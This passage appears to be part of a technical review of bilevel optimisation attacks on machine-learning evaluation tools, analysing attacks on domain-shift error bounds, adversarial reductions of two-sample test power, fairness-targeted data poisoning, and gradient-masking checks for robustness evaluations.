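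The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. With a constant of 0.5, the derivative in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4, and a direction with curvature 0.02 would lose 96% of its response. Damping therefore has the same bias as truncated unrolling.

In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) use damped implicit differentiation to attack image classifiers. They craft images against one model, aiming to fool others, and use the hypergradient to choose the attack's starting perturbation. They reject unrolling because of the memory and computation it requires. Their attack raised success rates on ImageNet by 26.2% across ten target models.

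However, the formula fits their problem poorly. The starting perturbation does not appear in their inner objective, so the mixed derivative, as they write it, is zero. The starting point affects the result only because the inner search stops before its optimum, and unrolling is the method that measures this effect. The experiments support the attack as a whole but are weak evidence that it works because of the implicit gradient.

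### Penalising a critic that is not the best

A third approach makes the critic a variable that the attacker may choose, subject to the constraint that no other critic has a lower training loss. An attacker who wants a low $F$ minimises

$$F(w,z) + \rho\,\big[L(w,z) - V(z)\big]$$

over both $z$ and $w$, where $V(z)$ is the lowest training loss and $\rho$ sets the penalty for exceeding it. $V$ is the "value function" that gives the method its name. Let $w_\rho$ be the critic that minimises this expression for given data. By the envelope theorem, the gradient with respect to the data is

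$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial z}(w_\rho,z) + \rho\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}(w_\rho,z) - \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}(w^*,z)\right].$$

This requires only two trained critics, regardless of the number of pixels, and no second derivatives. With $F = w$, the second critic is $w_\rho = z/2 - 1/(2\rho)$, and the gradient is exactly 0.5 for any $\rho$. With the target part $\tfrac12(w-z)^2$ as the objective, the gradient at $z = 2$ is 0.333 for $\rho = 1$, 0.476 for $\rho = 10$ and 0.498 for $\rho = 100$, compared with a true value of 0.5.

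A large $\rho$ reduces this bias but magnifies training errors, because $\rho$ multiplies the difference between two nearly equal gradients. If one critic is off by 0.01, the gradient is off by about 0.1 when $\rho = 10$ and by about 1 when $\rho = 100$. A small $\rho$ lets the attacker succeed against a critic the evaluator would never choose. At $z = 2$ and $\rho = 1$, the second critic for the target part is 1.33, while the evaluator would find 1. The attacker therefore has to test the final data against a critic trained in the ordinary way.

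Shen, Lin and Wang (2026), in *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*, extend the method to an inner problem that is a two-player game. Their inner problem trains a classifier against the worst weighting of several groups, and their outer problem sets how far the weights may depart from equality. They measure how much either player in the inner game could still gain by changing only its own choice, and they penalise this gap instead of requiring it to be zero. A critic chosen for its worst-group performance would pose the same kind of problem.

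Older methods replace the inner problem with its optimality conditions. Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) say in *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* that these methods often need strong assumptions, such as a convex inner problem. The value function needs only the definition of the inner problem.

### Critics as black boxes

An attacker may be able to obtain trained critics without knowing how the evaluator trains them. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, 2026) studies this situation. Its method, LeGo-BiO, changes one coordinate of the outer variable at a time, obtains a new inner solution, and divides the change in the solution by the change in the coordinate. It uses these finite differences only for $dw^*/dz$ and computes the derivatives of $F$ directly. In the example, moving $z$ from 2 to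 2.1 moves the critic from 1 to 1.05, which gives the correct derivative of 0.5.

Finite differences magnify errors in the inner solutions. If each of the two critics can be off by 0.01, the estimated derivative can be off by 0.2, or 40% of its true value. Qiu and colleagues prove that if the inner error does not shrink, the method reaches only a neighbourhood of a solution. Their bound on the remaining squared gradient is proportional to the squared inner error times the number of outer variables.

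One test of LeGo-BiO used adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The defender saw the perturbed images but not the loss that the attacker had maximised to make them. The resulting network correctly classified 77.18% of clean images and 39.08% of attacked images. A bilevel method that knew the attacker's loss reached 76.04% and 39.84%. In another test, on handwritten digits, less accurate inner solutions slowed LeGo-BiO but had little effect on the final training loss.

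Like other finite-difference methods, LeGo-BiO must train a new critic for every number in the data, so it is impractical against an image metric but more practical for a table with few records and columns. Qiu and colleagues suggest that existing ways of speeding up coordinate-by-coordinate methods could help.

Other methods use only values of the two losses. Aghasi and Ghadimi (2024), in *Fully Zeroth-Order Bilevel Programming via Gaussian Smoothing*, use random smoothing to estimate first and second derivatives. They give what they believe is the first bound on the number of samples that a method of this kind needs. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *ZOBA*, remove the inner loop. Earlier methods took many steps to train the inner model and solve the linear system for $v$ before each outer update. ZOBA updates the inner model, $v$ and the outer variable once per round, in parallel, using their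 values from the previous round. With 100 random directions and one sample of each loss, a round takes 602 evaluations.

In Rando and Vaiter's bound, the number of evaluations grows with $p(d+p)^2$, where $p$ is the number of inner variables and $d$ the number of outer variables. For a variant that avoids estimating the Hessian, it grows only with $d+p$. With 110 critic weights and the 10 million pixel values in 68 colour images, the first bound is about a billion times the second, ignoring constants. Rando and Vaiter tested both methods on finding a small perturbation that fools a classifier on many images at once, and both matched the accuracy of earlier methods in less computing time.

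All of these methods still need a smooth inner problem. LeGo-BiO's theory assumes a single inner solution that varies smoothly with the data, and Aghasi and Ghadimi assume a strongly convex inner loss. A critic that minimises the zero-one loss exactly still changes in jumps as the data varies, whether or not the attacker has access to its internals.

### Which critic to assume when several are equally good

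When several critics share the lowest training loss, the attacker has to assume something about which one the evaluator will get. An optimistic formulation assumes the critic that suits the attacker best, and a pessimistic one the critic that suits the attacker least. If $S(z)$ is the set of best critics and the attacker wants a low $F$, the two problems are

$$\min_z\,\min_{w \in S(z)} F(w,z) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_z\,\max_{w \in S(z)} F(w,z) .$$

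The choice between the optimistic and pessimistic problems makes no difference if $F$ is the critic's training loss, because tied critics have the same score, but it can matter a great deal otherwise. In the earlier ten-class example with two regions, the critics that minimise the surrogate with $-\log(1-q)$ have discrepancies from 0 to 0.1, so an optimistic attacker would expect an error bound ten percentage points lower than a pessimistic attacker would. Success in the pessimistic problem is stronger evidence against a metric, because the attack works whichever of the tied critics the evaluator finds. Penalty methods that let the attacker choose $w$ solve the optimistic problem. Evaluators who train several critics and keep the one with the largest held-out discrepancy move the outcome closer to the pessimistic one.

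Benfield and colleagues use the pessimistic formulation to train spam filters. The filter's designer moves first, and the spammer then adapts. In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer penalised the spammer for large changes, which gave the inner problem a single solution, with no ties. Benfield and colleagues drop the assumption of a single solution and report more accurate filters. They also explain why an optimistic assumption may be reasonable for attacks on training data, as in a 2015 paper by Mei and Zhu. There the attacker moves first, and the learner who responds has no reason to choose the worst outcome for the attacker.

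A pessimistic model can exaggerate what an opponent would do. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the spammer's best move against a small filter was to replace the message with meaningless letters. This gave the spammer a loss of 0.443, compared with 0.869 for a reworded scam that kept its meaning. The paper's model therefore requires the altered message to stay similar to the original, just as the pixel budget $\varepsilon$ limits changes in an attack on images.

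### Data poisoning, where these methods began

Bracken and McGill introduced bilevel problems to optimisation theory in the 1970s. An early use in machine learning was data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model's training data to make the trained model perform badly. *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning* (Chang, Nguyen et al., 2020) traces gradient-based poisoning to a 2012 attack on support vector machines by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov. That attack moved each poisoned point along the gradient of the test loss, accounting for how the trained model would change as the point moved. Later work applied the idea to logistic regression, recommendation systems and neural networks. For convex losses, attackers could replace the training problem with its optimality conditions. Attacking the half of the data that trains a critic is also data poisoning.

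Chang and colleagues studied a harder inner problem, in which the model must also be fair. Their criterion compares two groups' error rates separately for each true label, and the fairness gap is the larger of the two differences. The attacker chooses extra training data $D_p$ to add to the clean data $D_c$:

$$\max_{D_p}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(\hat\theta)\big], \qquad \hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathcal{L}(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p) \le \delta .$$

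Here $\ell$ is the loss on new data, $\mathcal{L}$ the training loss, $\Delta$ the fairness gap, and $\delta$ the largest gap the learner allows.

The attack simplifies the problem by replacing the loss on new data with the training loss, so that attacker and learner share an objective, and by turning the fairness constraint into a penalty with weight $\lambda$. At each iteration, it adds the available data point with the highest combination of loss and estimated effect on the fairness gap, then takes one training step. The attacker picks existing records instead of altering them, so the attack needs no gradient with respect to the data.

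One version of the attack updates an approximation of the fair model at each step. Another updates a model without the fairness constraint but still uses the fairness gap to choose points. The table shows the average fairness gap on test data from COMPAS, a set of US criminal records with race as the sensitive attribute. The attack added points equal to 10% of the clean data and kept their true labels.

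| Added data | No fairness constraint | Training gap at most 0.01 | Training gap of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Random records | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Attack that ignores fairness | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Attack that follows the fair model | – | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Attack that follows an ordinary model | – | 0.37 | 0.53 |

Under the strongest attack, the model with the strictest constraint became more than twice as unfair on test data as the unconstrained model was without an attack. Most of the added records came from the smallest subgroup, Black people with the rarer of the two labels. The fairness constraint gives this subgroup extra weight, so a few misleading records there can distort the whole model. Chang and colleagues' experimental design helped the attacker somewhat, because they removed hard-to-classify records from the clean data and made them available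 for the attack.

The attack that followed the fair model was weaker than the one that followed an ordinary model, although it was closer to the attacker's actual problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that its training steps may have settled far from the real fair model or failed to converge. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the inner model, because $\lambda$, the weight on the fairness gap, was also a hundred times larger in the stronger attack.

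## Two attacks carried out in full

Marchant and colleagues altered target images to push a model's true error above its error bound, retraining the critic as the images changed. Xu and colleagues altered one of two samples so that a two-sample test, trained on clean data and then held fixed, would miss the difference between them. Both studies replaced counts with smooth functions.

### The attack on the error bound

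Marchant and colleagues minimise the shorter objective given earlier, which is the critic's disagreement with the reference model minus the model's error rate. As before, the critic is trained on half of the target data and scored on the other half. The attack replaces each part that has no usable gradient.

| Exact quantity | Replacement in the attack |
|---|---|
| Critic's disagreement with the model | $-\ell_{\text{new}}$, which equals $\log(1-q)$ |
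| Model's label | a Gumbel-softmax sample from the model's probabilities |
| Minus the model's error | minus the cross-entropy, which equals $\log p_y$ |
| Best critic for the altered data | the current critic, after a few more epochs of training |

For each image, the attacker therefore minimises

$$\log(1-q) + \log p_y ,$$

where $q$ is the critic's probability for the label that the model gives and $p_y$ is the model's probability for the true label. The agreement term, $\log(1-q)$, falls as the critic comes to share the model's label. The error term, $\log p_y$, falls as the model moves away from the true label.

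The attack runs for 20 rounds of the alternating updates described earlier, regardless of the results. Each round consists of one gradient step on the scoring images, one on the training images with the same objective, and five epochs of critic training. The 30 critics are all linear functions of the model's logits, and the evaluator uses the best one. No pixel may change by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. Marchant and colleagues ran the attack once for each pair of source and target data sets.

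The step size is 8/255, twice the budget, and the attack has no schedule for reducing it. If the steps use only the sign of the gradient, as $\ell_\infty$ attacks usually do, the first step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to the edge of its permitted range. A later step in the opposite direction moves it straight to the other edge, so the attack never tries a smaller change.

### A conflict between agreement and error

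The agreement term and the error term can work against each other. Suppose there are two classes, and the model and the critic both give the true class a probability of 0.95. The error term pushes the model's logit difference towards a mistake with strength $1 - 0.95 = 0.05$. Averaged over the sampled labels, the agreement term pushes the same difference the other way with strength 0.14, and pushes the critic towards the true class with strength 0.90. The model and critic already agree, and the easiest way to increase their agreement is to make both more certain of the correct answer. For the attack to succeed, the image has to pass through a region where they disagree before they can share a wrong label. The per-class objective $G_j$ described earlier avoids this conflict because it fixes the wrong class in advance.

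The published error rates suggest that the conflict may have mattered. With half the images attacked, the error on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10, rose from 9.3% to 35.7%. If the attacked half was originally as easy to classify as the rest, the model erred on about 62% of the attacked images. The same calculation gives 49% for CIFAR-10 images with altered colour saturation, but 93% to 98% for several sets of larger photographs. Undefended networks usually misclassify nearly all images under an attack of this size. Image size alone does not explain the difference, because the rate is only 59% for iWildCam, a set of large wildlife photographs.

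### Results for the three losses

Marchant and colleagues used eight of the eleven original benchmarks and added iWildCam. They left out Camelyon17 because it has two classes, which makes the three disagreement losses identical. The original reference models were not available, so they rebuilt them and trained them only by ordinary risk minimisation. The experiment therefore excludes models trained to hide whether an input comes from the source or the target, for which the bound was already known to be weak.

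The attack altered 0%, 12.5%, 25% or 50% of the target images. The new loss gave the largest discrepancy of the three losses in 87.5% of cases without an attack and in all cases when half the images were attacked. Marchant and colleagues compared it with the better of the two older losses in each case, and report $p = 3.3 \times 10^{-4}$ without an attack and $p < 6.0 \times 10^{-10}$ with one. Their detailed results cover 17 pairs of source and target data, but a one-sided signed-rank test on 17 pairs cannot give a $p$-value below $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$. The smaller $p$-value could have come from pooling the results for the three nonzero attack levels, but that would treat three results from each pair as independent.

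A count of how often the true error exceeded the bound gives a more direct measure of the attack's success.

| Share of images attacked | Violations with $\ell_{\text{GLK}}$ | Violations with $\ell_{\text{RG}}$ | Violations with $\ell_{\text{new}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 of 17 | 0 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| 12.5% | 8 of 17 | 1 of 17 | 1 of 17 |
| 25% | 10 of 17 | 6 of 17 | 2 of 17 |

With half the images attacked, the numbers rise to at least 12, 9 and 4. Marchant and colleagues' loss had the fewest violations at the higher shares of attacked images, but it tied with Rosenfeld and Garg's loss at 12.5% and did worse without an attack, although Marchant and colleagues write that it had the fewest at every share. Without an attack, the two losses differed on entity13, a benchmark made from ImageNet categories, where the new loss gave a bound of 44.2%, below the true error of 46.5%, and Rosenfeld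 and Garg's gave 48.4%.

Part of the new loss's advantage comes from looser bounds. Without an attack, its bound was 100% for seven of the 17 pairs, and no attack can violate a bound of 100%. Across all 17 pairs, the bound exceeded the true error by an average of 41 percentage points with the new loss, 32 with Rosenfeld and Garg's and 8 with Ginsberg and colleagues'. A better critic should produce a higher bound, so the slack is not a fault of the loss, but it means that the violation counts partly measure how far each bound exceeded the true error before the attack.

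### How the violations arose

The attack broke the bounds mainly by making the model err more. On entity13, attacking half the images raised the true error from 46.5% to 69.7%, while the bound from the new loss rose only from 44.2% to 47.0%. On CIFAR-10 images with simulated frost, the error rose from 16.9% to 35.7% and the bound fell from 56.7% to 51.9%, so the bound still held. Marchant and colleagues advise against comparing individual pairs, because each result comes from a single run with several sources of randomness. Across the pairs, though, the error generally grew a lot while the discrepancy changed little.

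This is partly because the critics take only the logits as input. If an attacked photograph of a dog has the same logits as an ordinary photograph of a cat, a critic must give both the same label. Disagreeing with the model on source photographs of cats lowers the critic's discrepancy, so it tends to label the attacked dog "cat" as well. Ordinary adversarial images might therefore violate the bound without any attempt to influence the critic. Marchant and colleagues did not report an attack on the model alone, so their results do not show how much the agreement term contributed.

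### Which loss the attack used

Marchant and colleagues crafted the attacked images in their detailed results with their own disagreement loss, against critics trained with that loss. If this choice affects the ranking, it should disadvantage the new loss, because the images were made to fool its critics and not those trained with the older losses. The first place of the bound from the new loss is therefore not a result of aiming the attack at other critics.

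The same choice may make the older bounds look more robust than they are. An attacker who knew the evaluator used Rosenfeld and Garg's loss would craft images against critics trained with it, and might cause more than six violations at a share of 25%. A complete comparison would craft images against each of the three losses and test all three bounds on each set.

On some benchmarks, the attack reduced the older losses' discrepancies more than the new loss's. On living17, another ImageNet benchmark, attacking half the images lowered the discrepancy from 0.159 to 0.039 with Ginsberg and colleagues' loss but raised it from 0.312 to 0.342 with the new loss. This could mean that critics trained with the new loss are harder to fool, or that the agreement step did little against critics that kept training.

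### The attack on two-sample tests

In an early study of this kind, Xu and colleagues (2022) attacked two-sample tests by lowering their power, which is the probability that a test detects a real difference. The attacker moves the points $y_1, \dots, y_n$ of one sample within their $\ell_\infty$ balls and leaves the other sample, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, fixed.

Four of the six tests they attack use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares similarities within the samples with similarities between them. A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two points are, and the estimate is

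$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2 = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \big[k(x_i,x_j) - 2\,k(x_i,y_j) + k(y_i,y_j)\big].$$

Of the four tests that use the MMD, one has a Gaussian kernel with a learned width, and another applies a kernel to features from a neural network. The other two are classifier tests, with a classifier $f$ as the critic. The sign test counts how many points $f$ assigns to the correct sample. Its kernel is $\tfrac14\,\mathbb{1}[f(x)>0]\,\mathbb{1}[f(y)>0]$, and its squared MMD is the squared difference between the classifier's accuracy and one half. The logit test uses $k(x,y) = f(x)f(y)$, and its squared MMD is the squared difference between the two samples' average scores. This version is smooth wherever the classifier is. The remaining two tests do not use the MMD and instead compare the samples at a few learned locations or frequencies.

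### The test-power criterion

The attacker could simply lower the MMD, but a test's power also depends on how noisy the estimate is. For large samples, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, $\sigma$ measures the noise and $r$ is the threshold for reporting a difference. The $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ term dominates when $n$ is large, so Xu and colleagues use $\mathcal{F} = \mathrm{MMD}^2/\sigma$ as the criterion. Suppose a clean pair has $\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 0.04$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, so that $\mathcal{F} = 0.2$. Halving the squared MMD lowers $\mathcal{F}$ to 0.1. Reducing it only to 0.03 while doubling the noise lowers $\mathcal{F}$ to 0.075, which is better for the attacker. The statistician chooses the kernel to maximise this criterion on training data, and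 the attacker then minimises it on test data.

To fool all six tests at once, the attacker minimises a weighted sum of their criteria,

$$\ell = \sum_i w_i\, \mathcal{F}_i .$$

The attacker uses projected gradient descent with step size $\rho$ and keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate. The MMD compares points in pairs, so the gradient for one point depends on all the others, and the attack needs a lot of GPU memory for large samples.

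The search is more careful than the one used against the error bound. The step size $\rho$ starts at the full budget. At fixed checkpoints, the attack halves it if fewer than three quarters of recent steps lowered $\ell$, or if the best value has stopped improving. It then continues from the best sample found so far. The attack returns the best sample after 50 steps.

### The sign function that stays flat

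The sign test contains an indicator function, so its criterion has no useful gradient. To make it differentiable, Xu and colleagues rewrite its kernel as

$$\tfrac{1}{16}\,\big(1 + s(x)\big)\big(1 + s(y)\big), \qquad s = f/|f| .$$

But $f/|f|$ is still the sign of $f$, so the new formula equals the original kernel wherever $f$ is not zero. It removes the comparison that automatic differentiation cannot handle, but its derivative is still zero at those points.

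The weighted attack can still defeat the sign test because the other criteria move the points. The logit criterion is especially helpful because it pushes classifier scores together and moves some across zero, so it acts as a smooth surrogate for the sign criterion. Xu and colleagues also report that attacking the sign test alone lowered the power of both classifier tests on handwritten digits, which is harder to explain. Either their code uses something smoother than the published formula, or rounding errors left small non-zero gradients. Rounding errors could have a large effect because the attack keeps only the sign of each gradient coordinate.

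### Test power before and after the attack

Xu and colleagues ran the tests on five pairs of distributions. Blob and HDGM are synthetic Gaussian mixtures, and Higgs contains measurements of particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons. The MNIST task compares real handwritten digits with generated ones, and the CIFAR-10 task compares cats with dogs. The budget was 0.05 for the first four and 0.0314 for CIFAR-10. They rescaled pixel values to run from $-1$ to 1, so if the budget applies after rescaling, the CIFAR-10 attack allows the same 4/255 of the brightness range as the attack on the error bound.

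The table gives power in per cent before and after the attack. The tests allow a false alarm rate of 5%, so a power near 5% means that a test detects a difference hardly more often when one exists than when none does.

| Test | Blob | HDGM | Higgs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel | 100 → 13 | 100 → 26 | 100 → 3 | 100 → 9 | 100 → 19 |
| Gaussian kernel | 100 → 10 | 100 → 8 | 100 → <1 | 90 → 10 | 100 → 28 |
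| Classifier, sign | 100 → 2 | 100 → 11 | 97 → 7 | 100 → <1 | 100 → 11 |
| Classifier, logit | 100 → 72 | 100 → 9 | 98 → 8 | 100 → <1 | 100 → 12 |
| Learned locations | 99 → 15 | 100 → 50 | 83 → 26 | 100 → 6 | 100 → 8 |
| Learned frequencies | 96 → 10 | 94 → <1 | 68 → 6 | 39 → <1 | 3 → 0 |
| Any of the six | 100 → 85 | 100 → 73 | 100 → 42 | 100 → 21 | 100 → 43 |

The last row shows a simple defence that reports a difference if any of the six tests does. It helps less than it appears to, because six independent tests at the 5% level would raise at least one false alarm 26% of the time.

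Xu and colleagues set the weights $w_i$ by hand for each data set, giving more weight to tests that were hard to attack. When they raised the number of dimensions in HDGM from 10 to 25, the power of the learned-locations test under attack rose from 50% to 76%, while that of the other tests fell to almost zero. They suspect the weights no longer suited the larger problem.

They also argue theoretically that small perturbations can lower a test's power, but one step is wrong. Their Proposition 1 implies that the largest change an attacker can make to the MMD estimate shrinks towards zero as the test samples grow. The proof treats the expected change as zero, which is not justified for a deliberate perturbation. Moving every $y_i$ by $\varepsilon$ in the same direction can change the MMD by an amount that does not shrink with $n$. More test data may therefore not restore a test's power, and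 the tests on Higgs failed with 5,000 points in each sample.

### The max-min defence

Xu and colleagues also train a deep kernel to withstand the attack. With $\theta$ for the kernel's parameters, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \min_{\tilde S_Q} \; \hat{\mathcal F}(S_P, \tilde S_Q; k_\theta),$$

where $S_P$ is the untouched sample and $\tilde S_Q$ is the other sample with each point moved inside its ball. For each batch of training data, the method takes one attack step to lower the criterion, then updates $\theta$ to raise it on the attacked batch. This is adversarial training with a test criterion in place of a classification loss.

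| Power in per cent | Blob | HDGM | Higgs | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deep kernel, attacked | 13 | 26 | 3 | 9 | 19 |
| Robust deep kernel, no attack | 100 | 61 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Robust deep kernel, attacked | 19 | 0 | 23 | 98 | 91 |

The defence appears to work very well on images and poorly elsewhere. On HDGM it loses much of its power even without an attack. Training on a mixture of clean and attacked pairs restores that power to 100%, but power under attack stays at 1%. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the mixture lowers power under attack to 86% and 84%.

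The attack's weights cast doubt on the strong image results. When Xu and colleagues added the robust kernel to the attack, they split the ordinary deep kernel's weight equally between the two kernels. The original weight was only 1/109 on MNIST and 1/80 on CIFAR-10, so the robust kernel received less than 1% of the total weight on both. It received about 9% on Blob and 16% on HDGM, where the defence failed. The weights don't measure influence exactly, because the criteria have different scales. The ordinary deep kernel also collapsed on images with almost as little weight, so the robust kernel is at least harder to fool with an attack that gives it little weight. An attack with all its weight on the robust kernel would be a fairer test, but Xu and colleagues do not report one.

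### Later work on kernel tests

Later researchers looked for guarantees that do not depend on a particular attack. In *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, Schrab and Kim (2025) construct permutation tests, which set their threshold by repeatedly shuffling the data, and prove that they control the false alarm rate when some data are corrupted. Their kernel tests also reliably distinguish distributions that are far enough apart in MMD, and no test can reduce the required distance by more than a constant factor.

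*How fine a change can moments see?* (2026) describes an attacker who failed to evade a kernel test while trying to change a data set's topology, roughly its pattern of clusters and holes, and preserve statistics such as its mean and covariance. An MMD test with the usual kernel width barely detected the change (AUC 0.60), but a test with a quarter of that width or less detected it perfectly. When the attacker added a differentiable MMD term to the objective, the search found no solution within its optimisation budget. The task is harder than Xu and colleagues' because the attacker must preserve a specific change in the data, not just hide whatever difference exists.

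### Fitting the critic before or after the attack

Because their critic is frozen, Xu and colleagues don't need to differentiate through its training. Marchant and colleagues would need to, since their critic keeps learning from the altered data, but they leave this step out. Their attack is therefore cruder, relative to the difficulty of its problem, than Xu and colleagues' attack.

An experiment on MNIST gives some idea of how much depends on the frozen critic. Xu and colleagues crafted samples against one set of fitted tests, then ran tests of the same types, trained with different random seeds, on them.

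| Test | Power against the attacked test (%) | Power of a separately trained test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep kernel | 9 | 56 |
| Gaussian kernel | 10 | 15 |
| Classifier, sign | <1 | 42 |
| Classifier, logit | <1 | 47 |
| Learned locations | 6 | 6 |
| Learned frequencies | <1 | <1 |
| Any of the six | 21 | 75 |

The three tests that use neural networks regained around half their power without training on any attacked data. Two training runs can give quite different networks, and a perturbation fitted to one may have little effect on the other. A Gaussian kernel has a single learned width, so a second run gives nearly the same test and the attack still works. Linear critics on a few logits may also change little between runs. If so, retraining would protect the error bound less than it protects a test that uses a deep network.

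A classifier trained on the attacked samples would probably recover more power, because the attacked dogs still look like dogs to a person and a new classifier could also learn to recognise the perturbation. This is a realistic case, since statisticians who use classifier tests often train on part of the data they receive. Xu and colleagues show that their attack can make a test miss the difference when the attacker knows its parameters, but not that the attack would work against a test fitted afterwards.

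The violations that Marchant and colleagues found are less dramatic but stronger evidence of fragility, because they occurred even though the critics could adapt. Their attacker targeted an error bound, so it could also succeed by raising the model's error without changing the critic's score, whereas a two-sample attacker can win only by lowering that score. However, the critics had only the last five of their 100 epochs to adapt to the final images. Marchant and colleagues do not describe a new training run on the finished data, which would show how many violations remain when the critic is fully re-optimised.

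## Telling a weak attack from a robust metric

When an attack makes a classifier mislabel an image, anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on that image. A poor optimiser can miss such images, so it can only make the classifier look more robust than it is. With a re-solved critic, a poor search by the attacker still makes the metric look too robust, but the evaluator can also train the critic poorly. The discrepancy then comes out too small, and the attack looks more successful than it was.

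### Did the attack beat the metric or only the critic's training?

Let $\Delta^*$ be the largest discrepancy that any critic in the class can reach on the attacked data, and $\hat\Delta$ the discrepancy of the critic that training found. Apart from sampling error, the amount by which the true error exceeds the bound is

$$\mathrm{err}_{T'}(h) - \text{bound} = \big[\Delta(h,y^*) - \Delta^*\big] + \big[\Delta^* - \hat\Delta\big] - c .$$

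The bracket with the true labels $y^*$ is positive when no critic in the class is good enough. The other bracket is the shortfall from imperfect training. An attack that only disrupts the critic's training increases this shortfall and can violate the bound even if the class contains a good enough critic.

Suppose the model errs on 5% of source data and 40% of attacked target data, so a critic that matched the true labels would have a discrepancy of 0.35. The trained critic reaches only 0.20, and with a sampling term of 0.034 the bound is 28.4%, which is below the actual target error of 40%. If a longer training run finds a critic with a discrepancy of 0.38, the bound rises to 46.4% and is no longer violated. Failing to find a better critic proves much less than finding one, because a better critic may still exist.

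Marchant and colleagues' published results allow this test because they include scores for each attacked data set from critics trained on three different losses. With a quarter of the images attacked, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss gave a violation (a bound below the true error) in six cases, and the new loss gave a bound above the true error in four of them. Ginsberg and colleagues' loss gave a violation in ten cases, and the new loss avoided it in eight. All the critics were linear functions of the same logits, so in each case where the new loss succeeded, the class contained a good enough critic that training with the other loss had failed to find. The two remaining data sets, entity13 and entity30, are undecided. On entity13 the true error was 57.1%, and the highest of the three bounds was 42.8%.

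A critic that performs poorly after an attack may have been poor before it, so poor performance alone doesn't show that the attack disrupted the critic's training. On FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images, Ginsberg and colleagues' loss gave a discrepancy of 0.068 before the attack, compared with 0.440 for the new loss. After an attack on half the images, the values were 0.011 and 0.464. The gap between the two losses was 0.37 before the attack and 0.45 after it, so most of the gap came from the loss rather than the attack.

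Researchers testing a metric usually know the true target labels, so they can also look for a better critic by training one from the same class to predict those labels, then starting from it when they maximise the discrepancy. The evaluator, who lacks these labels, could not do this, but if the resulting critic restores the bound, the class was rich enough.

A false bound does the same harm to someone relying on it whatever its cause, so the violations that matter are those that remain after the full training procedure that person would use. The cause still determines the remedy. More starting points, longer training or another loss can correct a training failure, but if the class of critics is too limited, only a richer class can correct the violation, and it makes the bound looser. Rosenfeld and Garg saw this trade-off on the models trained to hide the origin of their inputs. When they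 switched the critics from logits to full features, every bound became valid, but the average distance from the true error rose from 0.09 to 0.19.

### Gradient masking

Research on classifiers has mostly dealt with the attacker's errors. Gradient masking means that a model has adversarial examples but no gradients that help an attacker find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one conference whose designers claimed that they withstood attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks within the designers' perturbation budgets defeated six of these completely and one partly, reducing four to 0% accuracy. Ordinary adversarial training, which did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

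Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget fail on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

A perfect optimiser would produce none of these results. For example, every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one, so the best attack cannot get worse as the budget grows.

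The unlimited-budget test also works for the error bound. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and the attacker replaces the target images with a copy of the source images, reordered so that each target label is paired with an image of another class. Every critic then disagrees with the model equally often on source and target, so the discrepancy is zero. With the numbers above, the bound is 8.4% while the true error is at least 95%. An attack that cannot break the bound with unlimited pixel changes therefore has a faulty optimiser.

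The absence of the five warning signs does not prove that a defence is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) criticised researchers who treated it as proof, and pointed out that the signs do not cover every case of masking. Their paper is about defences that add random noise to the network.

Guidelines did not solve the problem either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) set out good practice for testing defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used existing techniques to defeat thirteen recent defences, although the designers of nearly all of them had tried attacks tailored to their own defence. In several cases the designers had chosen a loss whose maximum was not a successful attack, so even a perfect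 optimiser would have failed.

### Scoring the finished data again

The first check is to keep the attacked data fixed, discard the critic used during the attack and train new ones. The tester trains each new critic for the full number of epochs, using several random starts and preferably several losses, then keeps the one with the largest held-out discrepancy and counts errors and disagreements using hard labels. This exposes an attack that worked only against one frozen critic, improved only the smooth objective or benefited from a critic that had not finished training. If the scores vary widely between starts, the tester needs more starts.

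An attack may produce its best data set before the final round. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that projected gradient descent in the four most-used Python attack libraries returned the final image even when an earlier one had fooled the model. An attacker on a metric can save the data set from every round and re-solve the critic for the most promising data sets. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck, so the published score should come from a fresh set of critics.

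### Watching the attack as it runs

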